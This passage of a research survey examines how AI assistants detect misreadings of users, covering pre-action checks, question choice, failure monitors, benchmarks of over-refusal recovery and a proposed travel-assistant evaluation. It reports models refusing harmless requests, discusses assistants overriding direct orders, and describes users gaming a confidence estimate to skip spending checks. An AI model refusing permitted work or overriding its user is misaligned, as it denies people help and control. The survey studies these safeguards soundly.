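Asking questions was also unusually useful in these tests. Whenever an agent asked about a vague request, the simulation gave it the complete original, so every question got the missing details. Any shopper would expect to specify those details. The traveller's first request, however, named a destination and a date, and an agent might well rate it as complete.

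### Checking just before the purchase

An agent can wait to decide whether to ask the user until it is about to take a critical action. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) presents InferAct, a method that pauses the agent before such actions and runs a check. The builder or user lists the critical actions in advance, such as clicking "Buy Now".

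In one example, a user wants white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches for under $90, and the agent is about to buy shades that the seller cuts to size. InferAct first has a language model infer the agent's task from its actions, which in this case is buying a white blackout shade that can be cut to size. The model then judges that completing this task would not complete the user's, because the agent has not specified 66 by 66 inches, so InferAct alerts the user. A model asked only whether the agent had done the right thing approved the purchase.

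To satisfy the user's request, the inferred task can be more specific than the request, but not less. For example, buying a grey bench with metal legs satisfies a request for a bench. If the inferred task doesn't satisfy the request, the model also checks whether the agent is still on track to fulfil the request, so that InferAct doesn't raise an alert about unfinished work.

InferAct had the best overall detection score in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model, though all the models are old. With Llama 3 70B, it missed none of the wrong purchases under $60 and 13% of those above, while the simple question missed 86% to 92%. About 72% of its shopping alerts were correct, but an alert before every purchase would have been correct nearly as often, because the shopping agent succeeded at only 30% of its tasks.

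The alerts were still useful when someone acted on them. Fang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play a user who knew the right answer and could review no more than half of the tasks. After three rounds of feedback, the shopping agent's success rate rose from 30% to 48%, compared with 57% when the simulated user reviewed everything. On household tasks it rose from 65% to 85%, compared with 87% with full review. A study with three real people also favoured InferAct.

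Fang and colleagues assume that the user's instruction is clear and complete. InferAct can therefore catch an agent that has departed from what the user said, but not one that has misread what the user left unsaid. The overnight flight would pass because it goes to the right city on the right day. Comparing the purchase with the user model instead wouldn't help, because the flight matches that too. The timing does carry over to the traveller's case. L rises sharply just before payment, so that is the best time for the assistant to state the assumption it is about to act on.

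### Which question to ask

Once an assistant has decided to ask, a standard way to choose the question is to pick the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. If we treat the ratings of the three interpretations (0.55, 0.30 and 0.15) as probabilities, asking whether the airline is the problem would provide 0.61 bits of information on average, because the answer is probably "no". Asking whether the cheapest flight that lands in time would be fine provides 0.99 bits, because it splits the possibilities almost evenly.

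In the ask-or-act rule, p is the chance that the action is right, so a question has value only if some answer would lead to a different action. An assistant that thinks a user is equally likely to care about price or duration could gain a full bit of information by asking which, but the answer wouldn't affect its choice if both preferences lead to the same overnight flight.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build on their earlier method for spotting features that a person demonstrated poorly. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The robot then learns something false about people and may waste its first questions correcting it. To avoid this, the new method has the robot keep what it learned about the laptop, erase what it learned about people and assume that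 a nearby apple doesn't matter.

The robot then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. Nearly all of its remaining uncertainty is about distance from people, so the most informative pair of movements differs mainly in that distance. The robot also tells the person what it is unsure about, so they know what to look at.

In simulation, this approach scored 13% higher than standard questioning after five questions and 11% higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, erasing the false beliefs and explaining the question each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer them (p = 0.23). One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others.

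The problem that participant noticed also appeared in simulation. Questions with explanations sometimes stopped helping after a while, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the rest. The traveller might say that they want to sleep before the appointment without saying whether that is worth an extra £200. An assistant that asks only about sleep could then book an option that costs more than the traveller would want to pay.

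The robot in the user study also received a correct list of poorly taught features, and it could ask only about features it already had. The equivalent for an assistant is to discard a doubtful belief before relying on it. If the traveller has refused twice and the assistant's model explains those refusals badly, the assistant should stop asking which airline the traveller prefers, because that question depends on a belief it has little reason to hold.

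### Helping without guessing the goal

All of these methods try to find out what the user wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) instead has an assistant do only the predictable part of a task and then stop. The method is based on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's next action influences what happens later. Someone typing a routine line of code has little influence, because anyone could predict the line. If the assistant types it, the person more quickly reaches a point where their choice matters.

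Their method, Empower, prepares training examples from finished programs. It picks a point in a program and has a language model calculate how likely the following text is, one piece at a time. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch that satisfies:

−log P(suggested text | program so far) < η

Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.4. Their combined probability is 0.83 after three pieces and 0.33 after four. The researchers' simulations set η to a value that corresponds to a lower limit of about 0.8, so the training example would stop after three pieces. The assistant never receives a description of the programming problem or the user's goal, and nobody has to rate its suggestions.

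Eighteen people tried Empower and an ordinary assistant on a Python problem, without knowing which was which. The ordinary assistant used the same language model without Empower's training and with a cap on the length of its suggestions.

| | Empower | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
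| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People preferred Empower, which made 38% fewer suggestions than the other assistant, and they deleted less of what they accepted from it. But they ignored or rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant, and the averages imply that they accepted fewer from Empower in total, about 17 each compared with 21. The improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which supports the idea that an agent can be more useful by doing less.

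A continuation can be predictable enough to pass the threshold and still be wrong for a particular user. Most people who have picked a cheap direct flight go on to enter their details and pay. An agent trained this way on past bookings could therefore lead a traveller to buy a ticket they don't want, because their reason for refusing it is unusual. The study also used a much looser threshold than the simulations, about 6% for a whole stretch of text, so a suggestion could be far from certain.

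This risk is tolerable in a code editor, where the user can ignore a bad suggestion or delete a few characters, so L is tiny. Ellis and colleagues tested Empower only on competitive programming problems, though they expect it to suit agents that act on a user's behalf. A travel assistant could use the method to fill in names and passport numbers but still stop before payment, however predictable the payment is.

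### When the user has already decided

Sometimes the assistant predicts that the user will regret a direct order. For example, the traveller says to book the overnight flight after all, but the assistant now knows about the appointment. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies such conflicts. It shows that when people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. It also finds that a wrong model of what the person cares about can undermine this advantage, and suggests that robots should lean towards obedience.

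Whether an assistant objects to the right orders depends heavily on its user model. Suppose 5% of users' orders are mistakes. An assistant with a good user model objects to every mistaken order and no others, while one with a bad model objects to half of all orders, mistaken or not.

| Share of users for whom the model is bad | Objections per 100 orders | How often the user was right when the assistant objected |
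|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 6 | 16% |
| 20% | 14 | 68% |

If the assistant's model of the user is bad for one user in fifty, an objection from the assistant usually means that the user has made a mistake, but if the model is bad for one in five, the mistake is usually the assistant's. The assistant can't use its own certainty to tell which, because it can be as certain with a bad model as with a good one. An estimate of how well the model has explained this user's earlier choices would be more helpful.

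Even in the better case, overriding the order would be wrong about one time in six. A less risky option is to point out that the flight lands at six in the morning, three hours before the appointment, and ask whether to go ahead. If the traveller says yes, the assistant should book it, since the traveller may have arranged to sleep at a friend's house or the appointment may have moved.

Leaving the decision to the user also takes care, because a list of options can steer them just as a recommendation can. If the assistant offers three overnight flights sorted by price, the traveller can choose only among flights it picked using a mistaken user model. When confidence in the model is low, the list should include flights that the model ranks low, such as a more expensive one that lands the evening before. It should also show facts that the model leaves out, including arrival times. A traveller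 who sees "arrives 06:10" next to the cheapest fare can correct the assistant's misreading or their own.

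## Testing whether the safeguard works

An assistant that misreads its user needs to notice the mistake before it pays for the ticket. A reviewer therefore needs to know the detection delay, which is the number of observations between when the model stops fitting the user and when the agent notices. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) showed how to calculate this delay for a robot before running any trials.

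### How long it takes to notice

The analysis treats the robot's learning as a system that changes over time. Its state combines the person's position with the robot's current belief, and every step the person takes changes both. A computer can work backwards from a target, such as the robot being 90% sure that its model doesn't fit the person, and find the steps that would reach it soonest from any starting point. This gives the best-case time to learn. Searching for the steps that delay the target longest gives the worst case.

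In one example, a robot in a simulated bookshop predicts that a person will walk to the door. It considers only two values of β, 1 and 0, treats them as equally likely at the start, and observes the person about every 0.45 seconds. Over 1,010 starting positions, the minimum time needed to reach a 90% probability that the model didn't fit the person ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations.

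The delay depends on what the person can do. Someone in the open space near the door can walk directly away from it, which fits the model poorly. In a cramped corner, every available step could be toward the door or toward somewhere else, so the robot learns slowly. The robot also takes longer if it starts out confident in its model. These figures are lower limits because they assume the person moves in the most revealing way.

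The same problem can occur in a conversation. The table shows how many replies the invented assistant, which sorts replies into four kinds, needs before it calculates a 90% probability that its model doesn't fit. The assistant has the same two values of β as before, and the table assumes that the traveller responds to every unsuitable flight in the same way.

| The traveller's response to each flight | Starting with even odds | Starting 90% sure that the model fits |
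|---|---|---|
| Rejects it | 2 replies | 3 replies |
| Asks for changes | 3 replies | 5 replies |
| Asks for more detail | 41 replies | 82 replies |
| Accepts it | Never | Never |

The chance of a request for detail is 24% if the model fits the user and 25% if it doesn't, so such a request is almost no evidence of whether the model fits. A polite traveller who keeps asking about luggage and legroom could talk to this assistant for a long time without revealing a poor fit.

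Knowing the worst-case delay can help a machine decide how long to wait before committing to a plan. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left in front of a driver who might go straight or turn. Starting with even odds on each, a car that committed after a third of a second usually collided, while one that waited for the worst-case delay kept an average gap of about half a metre. It also finished closer to its destination than a car that guarded against both possibilities throughout. Similarly, an assistant could hold a fare for a few replies before buying it. However, the car's worst-case delay assumes a limit on how strangely the driver will act given their goal, and nobody has a comparable limit for what travellers write.

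An assistant can shorten the delay by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this trade-off to text from language models, measures the average number of sound observations before a false alarm. An average of 100 means a 1% risk at each check, so an assistant that checks after every reply would wrongly flag about 18% of well-understood users within 20 replies. The replies that count as surprising also change during a conversation, so *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging each observation in light of what came before.

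An agent that notices a change in the user's goal must still act on it. In *AgentChangeBench* (2025), simulated users change their goals partway through a conversation. The benchmark counts the turns from the change until the agent acknowledges it, makes the first relevant tool call and achieves the new goal. On one set of airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of changes and a Gemini model from 49%, often after following the old plan for several turns. Both models are old now, but a reviewer could still use the three measurements to tell whether an agent is slow to notice a change or slow to act on it.

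*TurnFlow* (2026) tried to remove the delay by collapsing failed conversations into a single turn. Models recovered in only 1 of 64 cases where the user's goal had changed, which may mean abandoning an old plan is hard even without the delay. But they also passed only 3 of 22 collapsed cases they had reliably handled as conversations, so collapsing may have made the tasks harder.

### What early doubt can predict

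A warning is most useful early in a task, when an agent's confidence may predict the outcome least well. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. Five open-weight models stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded an AUROC of 0.60.

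Treating confidence below 90% at the halfway point as a warning caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the warnings were correct. Warning about every run would have been correct almost as often, since 62% of runs failed.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included an explicit change of approach, and the average run had more than eight. An agent's doubt about a search it has abandoned is weak evidence about the search that replaces it. Confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through the run, possibly because commands have lasting effects and agents changed direction less often. Probes of a model's internal activity may give earlier warnings. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites work in which such probes predicted failure from the first round.

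None of these experiments tested whether an agent had understood its user. A fit estimate describes the present, so it could correctly detect a misreading and still fail to predict the outcome. Suppose the traveller's second refusal triggers an alarm, the assistant asks an open question and the traveller ends up with a suitable flight. A reviewer who compares alarms with final outcomes would count this as a false alarm, even though the safeguard worked as intended.

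*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an evaluation protocol that avoids this mistake and several others. It recommends switching off any response to the estimate while measuring its accuracy, because stopping or redirecting runs changes which cases the reviewer sees. A separate test should then compare outcomes with the response switched on.

The protocol also checks confidence at several steps in a run and records whether it is too high or too low. In one test of a Qwen model on short research questions, the model's stated chance of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single score for the whole run hid this change by averaging the two errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step on the same questions.

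The estimate should also beat a simple rule that uses only information available at the time. On simulated household tasks, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agents' stated confidence. The AUROC was 0.76 for step count and 0.53 for confidence with Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.77 and 0.29 with Llama 3.1 8B, so a monitor relying on Llama's confidence would have done worse than chance. The rule must not use a run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends and often reveals the result. For the travel assistant, the obvious baseline to compare with β is a count of refusals.

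Lin and colleagues calculate margins of error by resampling whole runs rather than separate steps, because ten replies from one traveller are much weaker evidence about travellers in general than one reply from each of ten travellers.

Their household tasks also show that a warning may have to come early. The first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and at that step both models' average confidence in the action was about 85%. Agents got back to where they had been in about 60% of these runs, but at most 10% of the runs succeeded, because undoing the damage used up the remaining steps.

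### False alarms and patience

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an assistant misreads its user in 100 of 1,000 conversations. Its detector catches 80% of these misreadings and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 conversations. It raises 170 alarms, 80 correct and 90 false. The 830 conversations without an alarm still include 20 misreadings.

The result depends heavily on how common misreading is. The last column of the table applies the earlier rule for when to ask, with a gain of 1 for acting correctly and a penalty of 0.5 for asking a question that settles the matter.

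| Misread conversations per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | A question is worth asking if a mistake would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | More than 5.7 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | More than 0.06 |
| 237 | 190 | 76 | 71% | Any amount |

The figure of 237 comes from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some misalignment between the agent and the user's intent. The data come from one company's platform, and sessions on which the judges disagreed may differ from the rest, so a builder should measure the rate among their own users.

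In the middle row, one in ten well-understood users gets a needless question. If the 10% false-alarm rate applies to each reply instead of each conversation, 41% of these users will get at least one within five replies. Each needless question probably makes the next one more annoying, which raises c. Users may also start replying "yes, fine" without reading, so the assistant would learn nothing even from a well-timed question.

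Zhang and colleagues include this burden in their benchmark by giving simulated users limited patience. A question uses up some of it, a rejected proposal uses up more, and once too little is left, the agent has to act on what it knows. Asking still helped: in retail customer service, agents that couldn't ask succeeded 50% of the time, and the best ones that could ask succeeded 72%. In a web shop, the gain was only from 53% to 58%.

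Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on what the agent does next. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested failure monitors for simulated robot arms, where an alarm stopped the arm and restarted the task. They counted each restart as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. In their main tests, 11% to 14% of runs failed, and even a detector that caught every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it also interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful runs.

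Real monitors did worse. Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured them in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms did not reliably lead to smaller losses than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a restart, the extra loss fell to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous size. A travel assistant's question is much less disruptive than a restart, so the assistant can tolerate more false alarms, but it would lose that advantage if it handed every decision back to the user.

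Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found that accuracy scores can be misleading. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a "monitor" that only counted elapsed steps separated complete failures from successes perfectly. Conversations in which an agent misreads its user may also run long, so a detector scored only at the end could appear excellent just by picking up on their length.

### Recovering from too much caution

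Once an alarm has made an assistant cautious, the user should be able to make it helpful again by explaining themselves. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the benchmark CarryOnBench, whose simulated users have harmless goals but open with requests that look harmful. One user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that they are taking a marketing course. The benchmark contains 398 such requests and 5,970 conversations. Each request has a checklist of the harmless information the user needs, which is used to measure how much of it the assistant provides.

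The 14 models initially supplied between 11% and 38% of the checklist. They supplied between 37% and 75% over conversations in which the user explained their purpose, and between 15% and 50% over conversations in which the user never explained it. GPT-5.4, for example, reached 65% with explanations and 43% without. Thirteen of the models also supplied more over the conversations with explanations than in one answer when the purpose was clear from the start, but this comparison is less fair because the conversations gave them several messages in which to cover the list. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

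Recovery was riskier in some models than in others. Qwen3-Next-80B supplied the most useful information, but the average harmfulness of its worst message rose from 1.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale where 4 counts as harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose only from 1.5 to 2.1, while the model supplied half of the checklist. Starting with a flat refusal gave no lasting protection, since conversations with explanations ended at similar levels of harm however they began.

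Zheng and colleagues name three ways a model can recover badly: barely changing after an explanation, becoming helpful but sacrificing too much safety, and repeating old information instead of adding new information. Their example of the first, DeepSeek-V3.1, is less convincing because the model changed substantially. It gave 30% of the checklist before the explanation and 66% after it, just short of the 68% it gave when it knew the purpose from the start.

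Users who explained their purpose got replies that covered about 16 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average reply. Those who complained about the refusal without explaining got replies that covered about 7 points less than average. Complaining is a natural response to being misunderstood, so a reviewer should check whether the assistant becomes vaguer when a traveller just says "that's not what I asked for", since a vaguer reply would make the misreading harder to correct.

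CarryOnBench tells the reviewer that each user is harmless, but an assistant doesn't get this information. A scammer could also claim to be taking a marketing course.

### A test of whether the method transfers

To test whether language agents benefit from estimating β, researchers could run several versions of the same travel assistant on simulated users whose goals are known. Half the users would have goals inside the assistant's hypothesis set and half outside it, such as wanting to sleep before an appointment. Some of the missing goals should resemble listed ones, because a wrong goal can still explain a user's choices when preferences are correlated. People who haven't seen the hypothesis set should write the missing goals, because people who have seen it may choose goals that are easy to detect.

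Zhang and colleagues offer a good way to build simulated users. A fixed program decides what each user wants, reveals and accepts, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. If the language model made the decisions, it might make users more helpful or talkative than intended. The users can also change their minds without saying so, sometimes because of a question the agent asked. The benchmark limits these changes so that agents don't face more of them by asking more questions.

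Every version of the assistant would use the same language model, hypothesis set and fallback.

| Version | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Confidence fixed high | The cost of always trusting the user model |
| Confidence fixed low | The cost of never trusting it |
| Best fixed value in between, chosen on separate conversations | Whether estimating β adds anything to a sensible setting |
| Estimated confidence | How well the method works |
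| No estimate, but an open question after two refusals | Whether a simple count is enough |

The reviewer should compare versions that ask a similar number of questions per conversation. Otherwise the version that uses estimated confidence could do better only because it asks more questions. The comparison should also include a version that never uses the fallback. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a deliberately reversed monitor could beat random alarms, so beating chance is weak evidence that the safeguard works.

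Five measures would cover the main ways to succeed or fail:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harm | Losses from bookings that go against the user's real goals, especially ones they can't undo |
| Task success | Users who end up with a flight that suits those goals |
| Questions asked | All questions, with a separate count for users the assistant had understood |
| Detection delay | Replies between the first sign of a misfit and the assistant changing what it does |
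| Unwanted influence | Users who take a flight that they would have passed over in a plain list |

Evaluators need to count misreadings that the assistant never notices separately. Otherwise, a detector that catches only the obvious ones will seem fast. In the web-shop tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that couldn't ask questions adapted to changed goals in less than half the time the most successful agent took. But the tests timed only successful tasks, and these agents succeeded less often after a change, 46% of the time compared with 53%. It also helps to separate successes in which the agent learned what the user wanted from those in which it guessed correctly.

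The test needs to be large. If harm occurs in 10% of conversations with a fixed setting and 7% with estimated confidence, researchers would need about 1,350 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Users who go along and users who plan ahead

The test should include simulated users who accept whatever the assistant recommends, even when it is wrong for them. β stays high for these users, so the harm will show only when the recommendations are compared with the users' written goals. The reviewer should also test whether the assistant asks these users fewer questions as their acceptances accumulate. If it does, the safeguard is making the problem worse.

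Other users in the test should try to manipulate the estimate. Suppose a company lets an assistant book its employees' travel. One employee accepts three cheap flights that are free to cancel. If β can only be 0 or 1 and both values start out equally likely, the assistant is now 94% sure that its model fits. The employee then asks for an expensive non-refundable ticket, hoping that the assistant will skip its usual check. Another employee rejects two suitable economy flights. The assistant becomes 98% sure that its model doesn't fit and hands the decision to the employee, who picks business class.

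Letting old evidence fade makes the first trick harder but the second easier. A better defence is to limit what confidence can change. Confidence could determine how many questions the assistant asks, but never how much it may spend. The fallback should never give users permissions they didn't already have.

The method used for the bookshop robot could help find such tricks. Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated that a person could hide their destination longest by zigzagging. A reviewer could similarly search for the shortest series of replies that earns trust or triggers the fallback, then have a simulated user send those replies. The important figure is how much more that user gains than someone with the same goals who behaves normally.

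### Results that would count against the method

The method would have failed at its main purpose if users with missing goals suffered as much harm under estimated confidence as under the best fixed setting, with the same number of questions. If the two-refusal rule did as well as estimated confidence, there might still be a benefit, but β would not be needed to get it.

The safeguard should reduce harm without simply booking fewer flights for everyone. Users whose goals are in the hypothesis set should do about as well as they do under high fixed confidence, and be asked few extra questions. β should also fall before the assistant pays. If it usually falls only afterward, the estimate may be useful for the next trip but comes too late to safeguard this one.

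If the method did poorly with users who accept everything, that would limit its use but not refute it, because these users' replies give no sign that the model has misjudged them. But if estimated confidence harmed these users more than a fixed setting did, a builder would need a separate check before every high-stakes action. If users could gain by faking predictability or confusion, the builder should fix the permissions before relying on the estimate.

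Good results with simulated users would still have to be confirmed with real people, whose objections are less tidy. Researchers could use refundable bookings and ask people afterwards what they had wanted. They should also remove one part of the system at a time, as in the roundabout study. If the assistant does just as well when its β comes from a different user's conversation, estimating β from the user's own conversation isn't what made it safer.
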